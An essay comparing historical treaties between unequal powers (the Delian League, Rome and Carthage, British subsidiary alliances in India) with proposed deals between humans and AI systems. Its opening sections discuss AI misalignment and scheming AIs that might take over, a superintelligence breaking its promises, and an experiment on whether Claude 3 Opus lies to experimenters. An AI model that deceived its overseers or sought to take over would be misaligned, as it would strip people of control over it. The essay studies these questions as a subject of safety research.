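# Historical treaties between unequal powers as precedents for agreements between humans and AI

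## Treaties between unequal parties and the question they raise about AI

Powerful states have made treaties with weaker states and peoples since antiquity. Athens made them with the cities of the Aegean, Britain with Indian princes and Māori chiefs, the United States with Native nations, and the victors of the First World War with the new states of eastern Europe. In the last few years, writers have also used these treaties as evidence in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some hope that humans can make agreements with AI systems that may come to outmatch them. Others answer that the historical record is a good guide to how far such agreements could be relied on.

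### The dispute about deals with AI

The hopeful case for deals with AI starts from the worry that AI companies may build a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users do not want, and fail to notice or correct it. If that AI is capable but far from sure of winning a struggle with humans, it might prefer a deal to a fight. *Making deals with early schemers*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is about AIs that come too early to have a good chance of taking over but could help humans stop more dangerous systems later. Nardo (2025) gives the usual terms in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*. The AI stays safe and useful for a fixed period, say 2026 to 2028, and humans compensate it afterwards if they can verify that it complied. According to *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a journalist's survey of the idea in Transformer, the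 payment might be money or computing power, and the AI might provide evidence of its own misalignment in return.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have tried something like this on a small scale. They tested whether a chance to object to unwelcome tasks would stop Claude 3 Opus from lying to experimenters. In one version, an objection could also lead to a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time and that the researchers donated the money. But the money changed Claude's behavior no more than an offer to bring its dissent directly to Fish, so the trial is weak evidence that payment itself matters.

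*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, makes the more ambitious proposal that the law should let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue. Salib and Goldstein have in mind many ordinary exchanges, such as computing power for a cancer cure, each small enough for a court to enforce. They do not think humans and AIs could credibly promise not to destroy each other, because a breach would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

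*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task) would probably act like the Europeans who broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

The two sides are mostly talking about different promises. In Nardo's deal, the AI works first and humans compensate it later, so the humans could cheat. In the deal that If Anyone Builds It rejects, humans first let an AI grow into a superintelligence, and the AI gives them a share of the universe's resources later. If the treaty record shows that strong parties usually cheat, then an AI has reason to distrust humans now, just as humans have reason to distrust a superintelligence later. Alexa Pan, who studies dealmaking at Redwood Research, told Transformer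 that she expects AIs to be wary for roughly this reason, since developers gain a lot by tricking an AI into revealing its misalignment.

### What a treaty is, and who enforces it

A treaty is a binding agreement between self-governing parties. States make most treaties, but the definition also covers peoples whom Europeans did not regard as states. The Museum of Indigenous People, for instance, describes treaties between the United States and Native nations as formal agreements between sovereign governments.

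An agreement is binding if each party accepts a duty and the other may rightly complain of a breach, even if no one will enforce it. Inside a country, a court can order a debtor to pay, and officers can seize his property if he refuses. Between countries there are normally no such courts or officers. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, which *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses to mean the absence of an authority capable of policing agreements. Realist scholars conclude that states observe international law only as far as they wish to.

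Treaties are sometimes enforced against the stronger party, though. A rival power may punish a breach, an international body may have undertaken to act on it, or the stronger party's own judges may enforce the treaty. Under the United States Constitution, treaties with Native nations remain law, and the Museum of Indigenous People notes that many modern court decisions about fishing rights and land use rest on treaty language more than a century old. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point in reply to the realists. AI companies, their users and the police already act under domestic law, so a contract with an AI would not begin in anarchy.

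### The commitment problem

A party has a commitment problem when it cannot make a promise believable because it will later be able to gain by breaking it. Even if the party is sincere when it signs, the other side may be right to doubt that it will keep the promise.

Salib and Goldstein give an example. A seller owns goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. If both perform, each ends up with 3, up from 1. But suppose the seller must deliver first. Once the buyer has the goods, he does best to keep his money too. The seller expects this, so she never delivers, and both lose a trade they wanted. A court solves the problem because the seller can sue for the price, and the buyer knows it.

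Many of the treaties by which Native nations gave up territory closely resemble the story about the buyer and the seller, with land in place of the goods, a yearly payment in place of the price, and no court. But the seller in the story walks away and keeps her goods. A weak people facing a strong state often could not walk away, because refusal might mean losing the land anyway and getting nothing for it. A weaker party's signature is therefore poor evidence that it trusted the promise.

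Calling every broken treaty a "commitment problem" does not explain why it broke. Fearon criticizes writers on war for citing anarchy as a cause without explaining how it prevents a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting, and Powell (2006) warns that "commitment problem" can become a catch-all label. In treaties between unequal parties, two mechanisms can create the problem. The first is the order of performance. The weaker party hands over its land or disbands its army at once, while the stronger party is supposed to meet its obligations over decades. The second is a shift in power, which leads one party to see terms that suited both at signing as needlessly generous. Either mechanism can operate without the other, but many peoples faced both.

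### Four kinds of agreement

What a strong party stands to gain by cheating depends a good deal on what the treaty is about.

In an alliance, the parties promise each other military help, and the weaker one usually expects to keep governing itself. The Muwekma Ohlone Tribe's *Government Treaties with Native Americans* (2022) recounts that both the British and the Americans sought Native allies during the American Revolution, and that the Oneida and Tuscarora were among those who supported Washington's army. The weaker ally has leverage because it can withhold its help, but it loses that leverage when the war ends or the stronger party no longer needs the help.

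A cession is a transfer of land or authority by treaty. In return, the weaker party may receive an annuity, which is a yearly payment, or a promise that it can keep its remaining land. As with a buyer and seller, one party delivers first, and it is usually the weaker one.

Under a treaty of commercial privilege, a ruler lets foreign merchants trade on special terms, such as low customs duties and courts run by their own consuls. Both sides can profit every year that trade continues, and a breach puts that profit at risk. The profits may be unequal, though, and a privilege that a ruler grants freely can become a burden that his successors cannot end.

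Guaranteed rights are promises that a people may keep its land, religion, language or self-government. The party making the promise gives something up every year and may get nothing new in return. Salib and Goldstein see the same weakness in proposals to give AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Such a right is a transfer from humans to AIs, so the more generous it is, the more humans gain by taking it back. Trade has less of this weakness, so they put their hopes in contracts.

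Real treaties mix these kinds. A single treaty might end a war, transfer land, set an annuity and guarantee fishing rights, and the stronger party might then treat each promise differently.

### Three kinds of inequality

People who cite "unequal treaties" as a precedent often run together three situations that put quite different strains on a promise.

Some parties were unequal from the start. When Western powers imposed treaties on China in the nineteenth century, both sides knew that those powers could coerce China. The weaker party had little room to bargain, but the stronger one had less reason to sign anything it would soon regret.

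Other parties became unequal only after signing a treaty. In 1840, when the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs, Māori far outnumbered the settlers in New Zealand. Britain was the greater power in the world, but the balance was much closer in New Zealand, and the power a party can use locally is what matters. Immigration changed that balance within a generation, and the treaty's promises then had to be kept under conditions that neither side had expected.

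In a third group of cases, the weaker party became the stronger one after signing. Ottoman sultans at the height of their power granted trading privileges to European merchants, and European governments later enforced those privileges against a much weaker Ottoman state. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of Bengal, where the East India Company, a British trading company, offered to help Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's forces, become its ruler. Not long afterwards, the Company was ruling Bengal in all but name.

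If humans made an agreement now with an AI that later became a superintelligence, the balance of power would reverse. Humans are the stronger party today. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AIs as in "a very vulnerable epistemic position" because humans have so much control. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), expects the shift in power to make bargaining difficult, since AI capabilities may grow in sudden jumps and both sides can foresee that the terms will change. If humans expect to fall behind, they also have a motive to attack while they still can, which gives the AI little reason to trust any promise of restraint.

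Anyone relying on a treaty as a precedent should first check whether its balance of power resembles the one expected between humans and AI. Some of the earliest European colonists in North America were weaker than their Native neighbors when they made their first agreements, and only later became stronger. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the United States was usually the stronger party on the day of signing. Only the early treaties resemble a deal made with an AI before it becomes more powerful than humans. None of these treaties matches the extreme case, which Goldstein sets aside, of AIs that would stand to humans as humans stand to the ants whose hills they step on. A party that strong loses almost nothing in a conflict, whereas wars were a burden even for dominant colonial powers.

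### Grading a promise

A stronger party honored a promise if it delivered the substance of what it promised. An annuity that arrived some months late still counts. Land that a government guaranteed "forever" and opened to settlers ten years later does not, even if the government paid something for it, because the substance of the promise was the land. Outcomes fall into four grades:

- Kept: the stronger party delivered the substance for as long as the agreement ran.
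- Partly kept: it delivered some of its main promises and not others, or delivered them in a much reduced form.
- Enforced late: it broke the promise, and a court, tribunal or settlement later made good at least part of the loss, often to the descendants of the people who signed.
- Broken: it withdrew the substance, and nobody made good the loss.

"Enforced late" should be a separate grade because late enforcement is neither a success nor a complete failure. When judges restore a fishing right after a hundred years, the people who fish now benefit, but three or four generations have already gone without it.

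Three facts also need to be established for every case: what exactly the stronger party promised, how many years passed before the first serious breach, and which safeguard existed. A breach is serious if it took away the substance of a main promise. The number of years matters for AI because the proposed deals vary so much in length. The deal in Nardo's example requires two years of good conduct, so a historical promise that held for thirty years and then collapsed is an encouraging precedent for it, but a dismal one for a promise meant to last forever. A safeguard is any arrangement that makes a breach harder or gives the stronger party more to lose from it, such as a court, an outside guarantor or a rival power.

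### Why a count of broken treaties misleads

Many people say the United States broke nearly all of its treaties with Native nations. The charge is old. Bauer, in *Breaking Treaties*, cites Helen Hunt Jackson's *A Century of Dishonor* (1881), and the Muwekma Ohlone Tribe sums up the whole record as a history of broken promises. The charge may well be fair as a moral verdict, but it has several problems as a measure of the share of treaties that the stronger party broke.

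Counting kept and broken treaties can mislead because each treaty has many clauses, and some matter more than others. If a government keeps nine clauses out of ten but breaks the one that guarantees the land, a count of clauses gives 90 percent and a count of treaties gives zero, though in either case the people concerned have lost their country. A treaty that the government broke over land may also now protect a tribe's right to fish, so it doesn't fit a tally that classes each treaty as either broken or kept.

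A strong party can also evade a treaty without openly repudiating it. A state that promised to "protect" a smaller neighbor can later interpret protection as a right to choose the neighbor's ministers or command its troops. The full text of the treaty remains in force, so someone counting only formal breaches would conclude that the state had kept its promise.

Uneven records also bias the count of kept and broken treaties, though it is hard to say in which direction. Peoples who survived have archives, lawyers and descendants who remember the terms, while those who did not may appear only in the papers of the government that destroyed them, if at all. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes in a footnote that in some cases a European faction mostly kept its deal, and that some of those tribes are still around today. If keeping a treaty helped a people to survive, the surviving records overrepresent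 kept treaties. But survivors can also document a breach and take it to court, so historians are most likely to find breaches in treaties with peoples who survived.

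## How the alliances of Athens and Rome became empires

Athens and Rome both built their empires partly from allies who had agreed to much less than imperial rule. The surviving accounts come mostly from people on the stronger side or close to it. An Athenian general wrote the main history of Athens's allies, and a Greek friend of the Roman commander who destroyed Carthage wrote the best account of its end. Neither writer hides his side's harshness, but no Naxian or Carthaginian account survives.

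### The Delian League

In 478/7 BC, soon after the Greeks had defeated a Persian invasion, cities around the Aegean Sea asked Athens to lead them in continuing the war. They hated the Spartan commander, Pausanias, and Sparta wanted to be rid of the war. Thucydides writes in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that the allies were independent at first and deliberated in common councils. The allies kept their common funds on the island of Delos, so historians call the alliance the Delian League. Aristides swore the oath for Athens and threw lumps of iron into the sea, which historians usually take to mean that the alliance would last until the iron floated.

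Athens decided which cities would supply warships and which would pay money, called tribute. Thucydides puts the first assessment at 460 talents. A talent was 6,000 drachmas of silver, enough to pay the 200 men of a warship for a month at a drachma a day. Later inscriptions imply that the early cash payments came to only 200 to 250 talents. One explanation is that Thucydides' figure included the value of the ships.

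Most allies came to pay money instead of sending ships. Thucydides blames them for this, because they disliked serving away from home. Athens spent the money on its own navy, so a city that paid lost its ships and trained crews while financing a fleet that could later blockade it. When it revolted, it had neither the resources nor the experience for a war. (British officials later got a similar result in India by having princes pay for British-commanded troops.) Paying was a reasonable choice for any single city, since its few ships would hardly have changed the balance. But once most cities paid, the rest had few armed neighbors to turn to. Elsewhere, the *History of the Peloponnesian War* places more of the responsibility on Athens, which gradually deprived its allies of their ships. The two accounts can both be true, because Athens forcibly disarmed several of the cities that had kept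 their ships.

Naxos, an island state, tried to leave the alliance in about 470 BC, and Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thucydides says this was the first time Athens subjugated an ally in breach of the agreement, and it happened within about ten years of the oaths. Athens could argue that the oaths were permanent and that Naxos had broken them first by leaving. But that hardly justified taking away a member's independence, and forbidding members to leave gave Athens, as the strongest, a standing excuse to use force against them.

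In about 465 BC, Athens began a quarrel with the island of Thasos over markets on the Thracian coast and a mine that the Thasians owned. The quarrel had nothing to do with Persia. Athens beat the Thasians at sea and besieged them, and they asked Sparta, Athens's rival, for help. According to Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Sparta secretly promised to invade Athenian territory, but an earthquake and a revolt of its serfs, the helots, kept its army at home. In the third year, Thucydides reports, the Thasians tore down their walls, handed over their ships, agreed to pay tribute and gave up the mine.

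In 454 BC Athens moved the treasury from Delos to Athens. A recent defeat in Egypt had made the Aegean look less safe, which was a plausible reason for the move, but the allies lost whatever control they had over the money. From then on the Athenians gave a sixtieth of the tribute to the goddess Athena and carved the amounts given on stone. The first list, in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Athenian Tribute List, 454/3 BC*, records 300 drachmas for Thasos and 1,285 for Abdera, so Thasos paid three talents in tribute and Abdera nearly thirteen. Various states are missing from the lists of the next few years. Lewis (1994), in *The Athenian tribute-quota lists, 453–450 BC*, rejects the view that the gaps are an accident of which stones survive, and he doubts that many of the absent states were still sending ships instead of money. He infers substantial disaffection among the allies.

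Athens also began to interfere in its allies' governments and courts. In 440 BC it set up a democracy on Samos, took fifty boys and fifty men as hostages and left a garrison. The Samians revolted, and Athens besieged them. The *History of the Peloponnesian War* records that in the ninth month of the siege they agreed to pull down their walls and hand over their fleet. An Athenian decree for Chalkis, a city that had joined a revolt in 446 BC, left most cases to the local courts but gave an Athenian court the final decision in cases involving exile, death or loss of civic rights. Local politicians who opposed Athens therefore had reason to worry that, if they were prosecuted, an Athenian court would decide their case.

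When Athens and Sparta went to war in 431 BC, only Chios and Lesbos among Athens' allies still supplied ships. Six years later Athens raised the tribute to a total that scholars usually restore as more than 1,460 talents, over three times the original tribute Thucydides reports. It also required each city to bring a cow and a suit of armor to its main festival, under a decree translated in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees about reassessment of tribute of the Delian League, 425/4 BC*.

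The allies had joined for defense against the Persians, and Athens fought the Persians as it had promised. At the river Eurymedon in the 460s, Athens and its allies destroyed a Phoenician fleet of 200 ships that served the Persian king. But Athens broke its promise to leave the allies independent.

### The argument about equal fear

Mytilene, the chief city of Lesbos, revolted against Athens in 428 BC. Thucydides gives its envoys a speech asking Sparta for help, much of it about why nobody could trust Athens's promises. They argue that an alliance is secure only if each side fears the other equally, because a side that wants to encroach then knows it would have no advantage.

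The envoys explain how Athens escaped this restraint. The allies could not unite to defend themselves because there were so many of them, each with its own vote. Athens led the stronger allies against the weaker ones first and left the strongest until last, when they would have no one to join. It spared Mytilene partly because Mytilene's navy might go over to Sparta, and partly because having a free ally join its campaigns made them look just. The envoys expected both reasons to weaken as Athens grew, and this shift in power created a commitment problem. Since Athens could choose when to attack and Mytilene could not, they thought it foolish to wait.

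Mytilene's envoys were asking for military help, so they had a motive to make an Athenian attack sound inevitable. Athens had left Mytilene self-governing for half a century, and Mytilene had been trying to force the rest of Lesbos under its rule. Because Mytilene revolted, nobody can know whether Athens would have left it alone for another fifty years, but Athens' treatment of Naxos, Thasos and Samos is good evidence for the envoys' view.

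Sparta accepted the alliance, but its fleet came too late. The Athenian assembly voted to kill every man in Mytilene, then narrowly changed its mind the next day. Diodotus, who argued for mercy, told the Athenians to ignore justice and consider their interest. He said that a ruined city would pay no revenue, and that rebels who expected to die anyway would never surrender early. Athens still executed slightly more than a thousand men, took the fleet and divided most of the land on Lesbos into 3,000 lots. It reserved 300 for the gods, and the Lesbians farmed the other 2,700 for an annual rent of two minae per lot, or 90 talents in total.

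The Melian Dialogue, later in the same history, gives the argument from the other side. In 416 BC Athens demanded submission and tribute from Melos, an island that had never joined the league. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice because they thought it mattered only between parties of equal power. When the Melians offered to stay neutral, the envoys answered that Athens's subjects would see this as weakness. The Melians held out, hoping for Spartan help that never came. Athens killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and sent its own settlers.

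The Mytileneans thought an agreement was unsafe unless both sides feared each other equally, but the Athenians at Melos saw no need for a fair agreement at all. Their worry about looking weak also weakens Diodotus's case for leniency, because an empire that rests on fear may become less secure whenever it lets even a harmless small state go free. But Thucydides composed these speeches himself, so they are better evidence of how a well-informed Athenian understood the empire than of what anyone said.

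### A league with written guarantees

Athens lost the war and its empire in 404 BC. A generation later it needed allies against Sparta and had to persuade cities that remembered the first league. Its offer survives on stone, in a decree that a man named Aristoteles proposed in 377 BC. According to the translation in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree inviting states to join the Second Athenian League, 378/7 BC*, each member could choose its own constitution and would have no garrison, governor or tribute imposed on it. The Athenians renounced all public and private property they held in members' territory and promised to acquire no more, even as security for a loan.

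The decree also allowed anyone from an allied city who caught an Athenian acquiring such property to report it to the allies' representatives, who would sell the property and give the informer half the proceeds. Anyone who proposed to annul the decree would lose his civic rights and his property, and the Athenians and the allies would try him, with death or exile as the penalty. If executed, he could not be buried in Attica or in allied territory.

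The land clause was the stronger of the two because the allies could enforce it in their own territory without waiting for Athens. The penalty for proposing repeal threatened politicians who openly attacked the promises, but it did little to stop a general from putting a garrison in an allied city while the decree remained in force.

Athens kept some of its promises better than others. It never brought back the hated word "tribute," but by the late 370s members were paying "contributions" instead. The ban on landholding seems to have held inside members' territory, though in 365 BC Athens sent settlers to Samos, which was not a member, and this probably did not reassure the members. By 357/6 BC Athens had a garrison on Andros and a governor in a city on Amorgos, both islands listed as allies in the decree. Around the same time Chios, Rhodes, Cos and Byzantium left the league. Athens fought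 them for two years, failed and let them go. What remained of the league lasted until Philip II of Macedon defeated Athens in 338 BC.

Athens partly kept these promises. The ban on garrisons lasted perhaps twenty years, about twice as long as the independence of the first league's members. The decree may have contributed, but Athens was also much weaker in the fourth century. Sparta, Thebes and Persia could all exploit a quarrel between Athens and its allies, and the members that left still had fleets. The second league alone cannot show how much of the difference came from the written guarantees.

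### Rome's allies and friendly kings

Rome also expanded through treaties. Historians call a treaty equal if each side owed the other the same help, as in the treaty that Roman tradition dates to 493 BC between Rome and its Latin neighbors. In an unequal treaty, the other side also promised to uphold the majesty of the Roman people, a clause Rome imposed on the Aetolians of central Greece in 189 BC. A Roman jurist later explained that such a clause made the other side inferior but left it free, just as a patron's client was a free man of lower standing. No text defined what majesty required, so in practice Rome decided. Historians doubt that the Romans themselves treated "equal" and "unequal" as formal classes of treaty, and even an ally with an equal treaty could seldom risk refusing Rome.

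Unlike Athens, Rome took soldiers rather than tribute from its Italian allies, so they kept large numbers of men who had fought beside the legions and knew Roman methods. In 91 BC many of these allies revolted, largely because Rome would not make them citizens. Rome won most of the fighting but granted citizenship to nearly all of Italy within a few years. Allies who still supplied troops could force a concession that the tribute-paying members of the Delian League never won, which fits Thucydides' account of why paying tribute was dangerous.

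Outside Italy, Rome often left kings on their thrones as "friends and allies." A friendly king ruled his own people, followed Rome's lead in foreign affairs and sent troops on request. The relationship was largely personal, and a successor usually needed Roman approval. In AD 17 the emperor Tiberius summoned the aged king of Cappadocia, in modern Turkey, to Rome. The king died there, and Tiberius made the kingdom a province and used its revenue to halve a sales tax at Rome. The Bosporan kingdom, on the north coast of the Black Sea, kept its own kings under Roman patronage for more than three centuries, probably with one short interruption under Nero. It was remote, and its kings dealt with the peoples of the steppe more cheaply than a Roman army could have. The rulers of both kingdoms were officially friends of Rome, so the title alone did not protect a kingdom from annexation.

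### Carthage, 201–146 BC

Carthage, a trading city near modern Tunis, had fought Rome for control of the western Mediterranean and lost decisively at Zama in 202 BC. In Livy's account, reproduced in *Livy on the Battle of Zama (202bc)*, the Roman war council at first wanted to destroy the city. It chose peace because besieging such a large, well-fortified city would take a long time and Scipio, the Roman commander, feared that his successor would get the credit.

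The treaty of 201 BC left Carthage its own laws and its African territory. Carthage gave up its elephants and all but ten of its warships. According to the later Greek historian Appian in *Punic Wars*, it also had to surrender prisoners and deserters, stop hiring Celtic and Ligurian mercenaries, and never attack Masinissa, the king of neighboring Numidia, or any other friend of Rome. Carthage had to pay Rome for fifty years. Mommsen, in *The History of Rome*, puts the annual payment at 200 talents, or 10,000 in all, while Appian puts it at 250.

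Two of the treaty's terms were especially dangerous together. Carthage could not make war, even in Africa, without Rome's permission, and it had to restore to Masinissa any land that had belonged to him or his ancestors. Nobody had settled the boundaries of that land. Masinissa seized one district after another, and Carthage could only appeal to Rome, which was his patron and usually favored him.

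Carthage largely complied with the treaty for half a century. It kept up its payments, offered in 191 BC to pay off the whole debt early, and helped Rome in its wars against three kings. Around the time the last payment fell due, it sent an army against Masinissa without Rome's permission and lost. This breached the treaty and gave Rome a legal ground for war. In *Punic Wars 11-20*, Appian reports that the Carthaginians condemned the responsible generals to death and asked how they could atone. The Senate replied that they must make it right with the Roman people, but would not explain what that meant.

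Rome declared war in 149 BC and took Carthage apart in stages:

- The Senate publicly promised that Carthage would keep its freedom and its lands if it sent 300 children of its leading families as hostages within thirty days and obeyed the consuls, the two Roman commanders. The consuls already had secret orders to raze the city.
- Carthage sent the children. The consuls then demanded its weapons, and Carthage handed over armor for 200,000 men and 2,000 catapults.
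- Once they had the weapons, the consuls ordered the Carthaginians to leave their city and settle at least ten miles from the sea.

Each concession made the next demand easier to enforce. The Carthaginians suspected this when they sent the hostages, since Rome had given no security for their return, but they thought refusing was more dangerous. They refused the last demand, rearmed as best they could and held out for three years. In 146 BC the Romans stormed and destroyed the city and sold some 50,000 survivors into slavery.

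Greeks at the time disagreed about whether Rome had broken its word. Polybius, in *The Third Punic War, 149-146 BCE*, stresses that the Carthaginian envoys had surrendered unconditionally before the Senate promised them anything, and that those who surrendered to Rome this way kept no rights, even to temples and tombs. He also notes that the Senate's answer did not mention the city itself. Rome's defenders, Polybius reports, argued that treachery means violating a sworn or written agreement, and that Rome had violated none. Critics replied that Rome had revealed its terms one at a time until Carthage had no hope of help. The defenders may have been right about the wording, but Rome had promised freedom and land to get the hostages, and it withdrew the substance of that promise within months.

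### Plan or drift

Historians still dispute whether Rome built its empire deliberately. An older school held that Rome mostly reacted to threats and ended up ruling the states it had defeated. William Harris argued in the 1970s that Roman aristocrats wanted regular wars for glory and plunder. Arthur Eckstein later answered that most ancient states were just as aggressive as Rome, because there was no authority above any of them, and that Rome was better at gaining allies.

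The evidence suggests that Rome drifted toward destroying Carthage for most of the period and planned it only at the end. If Rome had already been set on destroying Carthage in 201 BC, it would have had little reason to offer terms lasting fifty years. Polybius reports that some Greeks thought Rome had only gradually acquired the lust for domination that had earlier ruined Athens and Sparta. By the 150s, though, according to Polybius, the Romans had firmly decided on war and were looking for a pretext that foreigners would accept. They disagreed so much about how the war would look abroad that they nearly gave it up.

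## British treaties with the Indian princely states

Britain governed much of India through rulers it left on their thrones, as Rome had done with its friendly kings. The Indian States Committee (1929), a British government inquiry, counted 562 such states and estates, with about two-fifths of India's land and a fifth of its people. Only forty had treaties. The others relied on lesser written grants or on British recognition alone. The East India Company, which had its own army, made most of the treaties before 1820, and the British Crown took them over in 1858.

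### Mir Jafar and the Company in Bengal

In 1757 the East India Company was fighting the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal, whose army outnumbered its own by more than ten to one. The Company made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, who promised it trading privileges and enormous payments in return for making him nawab. Mir Jafar held back his troops at the battle of Plassey, and the Company gave him the throne.

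Mir Jafar could not pay the East India Company, and he now needed its soldiers to stay in power. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it three districts. When Mir Qasim tried to stop the Company's men from abusing their exemption from customs duties, the Company drove him out and restored Mir Jafar. In 1765, the year Mir Jafar died, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

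The East India Company gave Mir Jafar the throne of Bengal, as it had promised. His mistake was to take on a debt to the Company that he could not pay, when only its army could protect him. Within eight years, the Company went from being the weaker power in Bengal to being its real ruler.

### How a subsidiary alliance worked

The Company later turned this kind of dependence into a standard treaty, the subsidiary alliance. The ruler paid a yearly subsidy for Company troops stationed in his country under British officers. He dealt with other powers only through the Company and accepted a Resident, a British official who lived at his court and advised him.

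An Indian prince who paid the East India Company to station troops in his state gained protection from his neighbors. But he owed the subsidy in cash every year, while his income depended on the harvest. When he fell behind, the Company asked for land whose taxes would cover the troops permanently. This left him with less revenue for an army of his own, and the British troops in his state could remove him.

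Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, reports that Britain conquered 176 of the 269 modern districts it annexed and gained another 61 through cessions or grants, usually to settle unpaid debts or tribute.

The alliance also tended to make government worse. Thomas Munro, a Company soldier and administrator, warned in 1817 that Indians normally got rid of a bad ruler through a palace coup or rebellion, and that British troops now prevented both. A ruler protected this way had less reason to govern well. Britain could then cite his bad government as a reason to take over.

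### Awadh and Hyderabad

This happened in Awadh (which the British called Oudh), a rich kingdom on the Ganges plain. Its nawabs had paid for Company troops since the 1770s and had often fallen behind on the payments. In 1801 the nawab was not badly behind, but Governor-General Wellesley was forcing a larger garrison on him. When the nawab warned that he might be unable to pay for it, Wellesley demanded land.

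Under the treaty of 1801, the nawab ceded about half his territory and disbanded most of his army. The Company gave up the subsidy and guaranteed the rest of the territory to him and his heirs. He also had to follow British advice and set up an administration "conducive to the prosperity of his subjects," a clause that Iyer quotes. No court or neutral party was responsible for judging whether he had done so.

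Awadh was no military threat after that, and its rulers lent the Company large sums, some of it for a war with Nepal. But in 1856 Governor-General Dalhousie accused the king, Wajid Ali Shah, of misrule and asked him to sign away his government. He refused, and the Company annexed Awadh. There was real disorder in Awadh, and William Sleeman, a former Resident, had described widespread violence and extortion there, though he had advised against annexation. The king may have broken the clause on good government, but when the Company withdrew its guarantee after 55 years, it kept the land it had received in exchange.

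Hyderabad, the largest of the states, had a similar alliance and survived. In 1800 the Company promised its ruler, the Nizam, that it had "no manner of concern" with his subjects or servants, over whom he had absolute authority. The Indian States Committee found that by 1804 the British were pressing him to appoint their candidate as chief minister. In 1853 he handed over the administration of Berar, a rich cotton province, to pay for another British-commanded force that the treaty had not required him to maintain in peacetime.

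Hyderabad survived partly because of timing. In an 1848 private letter that Iyer cites, Dalhousie named Hyderabad and Awadh as kingdoms that would soon come under British management. The rebellion of 1857 began before he or his successors had done this in Hyderabad, and the state's chief minister kept it on Britain's side.

### The doctrine of lapse

Many treaties guaranteed a throne to a ruler and his "heirs and successors." Under Hindu law a man without a son could adopt one as his heir, and earlier British officials had usually recognized these adoptions. Dalhousie argued that an adopted son could inherit a dependent ruler's private property, but could inherit the state only with British consent. He generally refused consent, and the state then "lapsed" to the Company.

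- Satara was a state the British themselves had re-created in 1819 and granted in perpetuity. Its raja adopted a son shortly before he died in 1848, and Dalhousie annexed it anyway.
- At Jhansi the raja adopted a five-year-old relative the day before his death in 1853, with British officers present. His widow, Lakshmibai, protested in vain and later became a leader of the rebellion.
- The raja of Nagpur died the same year without having adopted anyone, so Dalhousie had a better case there, though the royal widows wanted to adopt an heir.

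According to Iyer, fifteen rulers died without natural heirs in the twelve years before Dalhousie arrived, and the British annexed one of their states for that reason. Eight more died without natural heirs under Dalhousie, who recommended annexing all eight states. Four were permanently annexed. In the other four cases, the Company's directors in London blocked the annexation, Dalhousie's successor reversed it, an earlier agreement protected the state, and a nephew succeeded. The treaties had not changed, but the protection they gave depended a great deal on how one official read the word "heirs" and on whether a superior or successor disagreed with him.

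### Why the annexations stopped

In 1857 Indian soldiers of the Company's army mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. Britain suppressed it, ended the Company's rule and issued a proclamation in Queen Victoria's name. In it, the queen accepted the Company's treaties with the princes and promised that they would be "scrupulously maintained" (Milestone Documents, *Queen Victoria Proclamation about India*). She also said she wanted no more territory. In 1862 her viceroy, Lord Canning, sent the princes written guarantees that Britain would recognize adopted heirs.

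Britain largely kept these promises about territory. Iyer finds only one district in her data that passed to Britain after 1857, and Britain gave other land in exchange for it. Britain also passed up several good pretexts for annexation. In 1875 it took control of Baroda during an inquiry into the ruler's conduct. The Qatar Digital Library's *Proclamation issued by order of the Viceroy and Governor General in Council* records a promise to restore an Indian administration afterwards, and Britain did so under an adopted heir. In 1881 it returned Mysore to an adopted prince after fifty years of British administration. In 1891, after officials in Manipur beheaded five British officers, Britain executed those responsible but put another member of the royal family on the throne.

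Fear of another revolt is one explanation for why the British stopped annexing princely states after the rebellion of 1857. Historians disagree about the causes of the rebellion, but some of the hardest fighting was in Awadh and around Jhansi, which Dalhousie had annexed a few years before. The princes had also been useful to the British. Several sent troops or supplies, and Canning compared their states to breakwaters that had stopped the revolt from becoming one great wave. If the British had then annexed the states of princes who had helped them, the other princes would have concluded that loyalty would not protect them.

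Fear and gratitude explain the sudden change better than cost does. Indirect rule was cheap, and the war had left the Indian government with heavy debts, but indirect rule had been cheap before 1857 too. Britain also still had states worth taking. It had already annexed much of the best farmland, but not Hyderabad, which Dalhousie had wanted.

### Paramountcy

Britain was much less careful to respect the rulers' right to govern their own states. It claimed paramountcy, a supreme authority over the states that went beyond the treaties, and used it to settle disputed successions, remove rulers and take over administrations. Between 1858 and 1947, the British deposed a ruler in 21 of the 71 states that Iyer studied for that period.

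In the Baroda case, the viceroy said he could not use British troops to protect a ruler "in a course of wrong-doing" because Britain would share the blame. The argument was reasonable, but it turned a promise of protection into a right to interfere. Britain could claim responsibility for more of a prince's government the more completely it protected him.

Berar shows how little formal sovereignty could mean. In 1902 the viceroy, Lord Curzon, persuaded the Nizam to lease the province permanently to Britain, which went on governing it. Curzon's telegram in the Qatar Digital Library's *Telegraphic Correspondence with the Secretary of State for India* (1902) reports that a late change, made at the Nizam's request, expressly reaffirmed his sovereignty over Berar. Curzon thought this a slight alteration that he could not refuse.

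In 1925, a later Nizam asked Britain to return Berar and claimed that, foreign affairs aside, he was as independent inside Hyderabad as the British were in British India. The viceroy, Lord Reading, answered in March 1926 that British supremacy was "not based only upon treaties" and existed independently of them. He said that no prince could negotiate with Britain as an equal, and that Britain would decide any dispute between itself and a state, with an arbitration court able only to advise it. Reading refused to appoint a commission on Berar.

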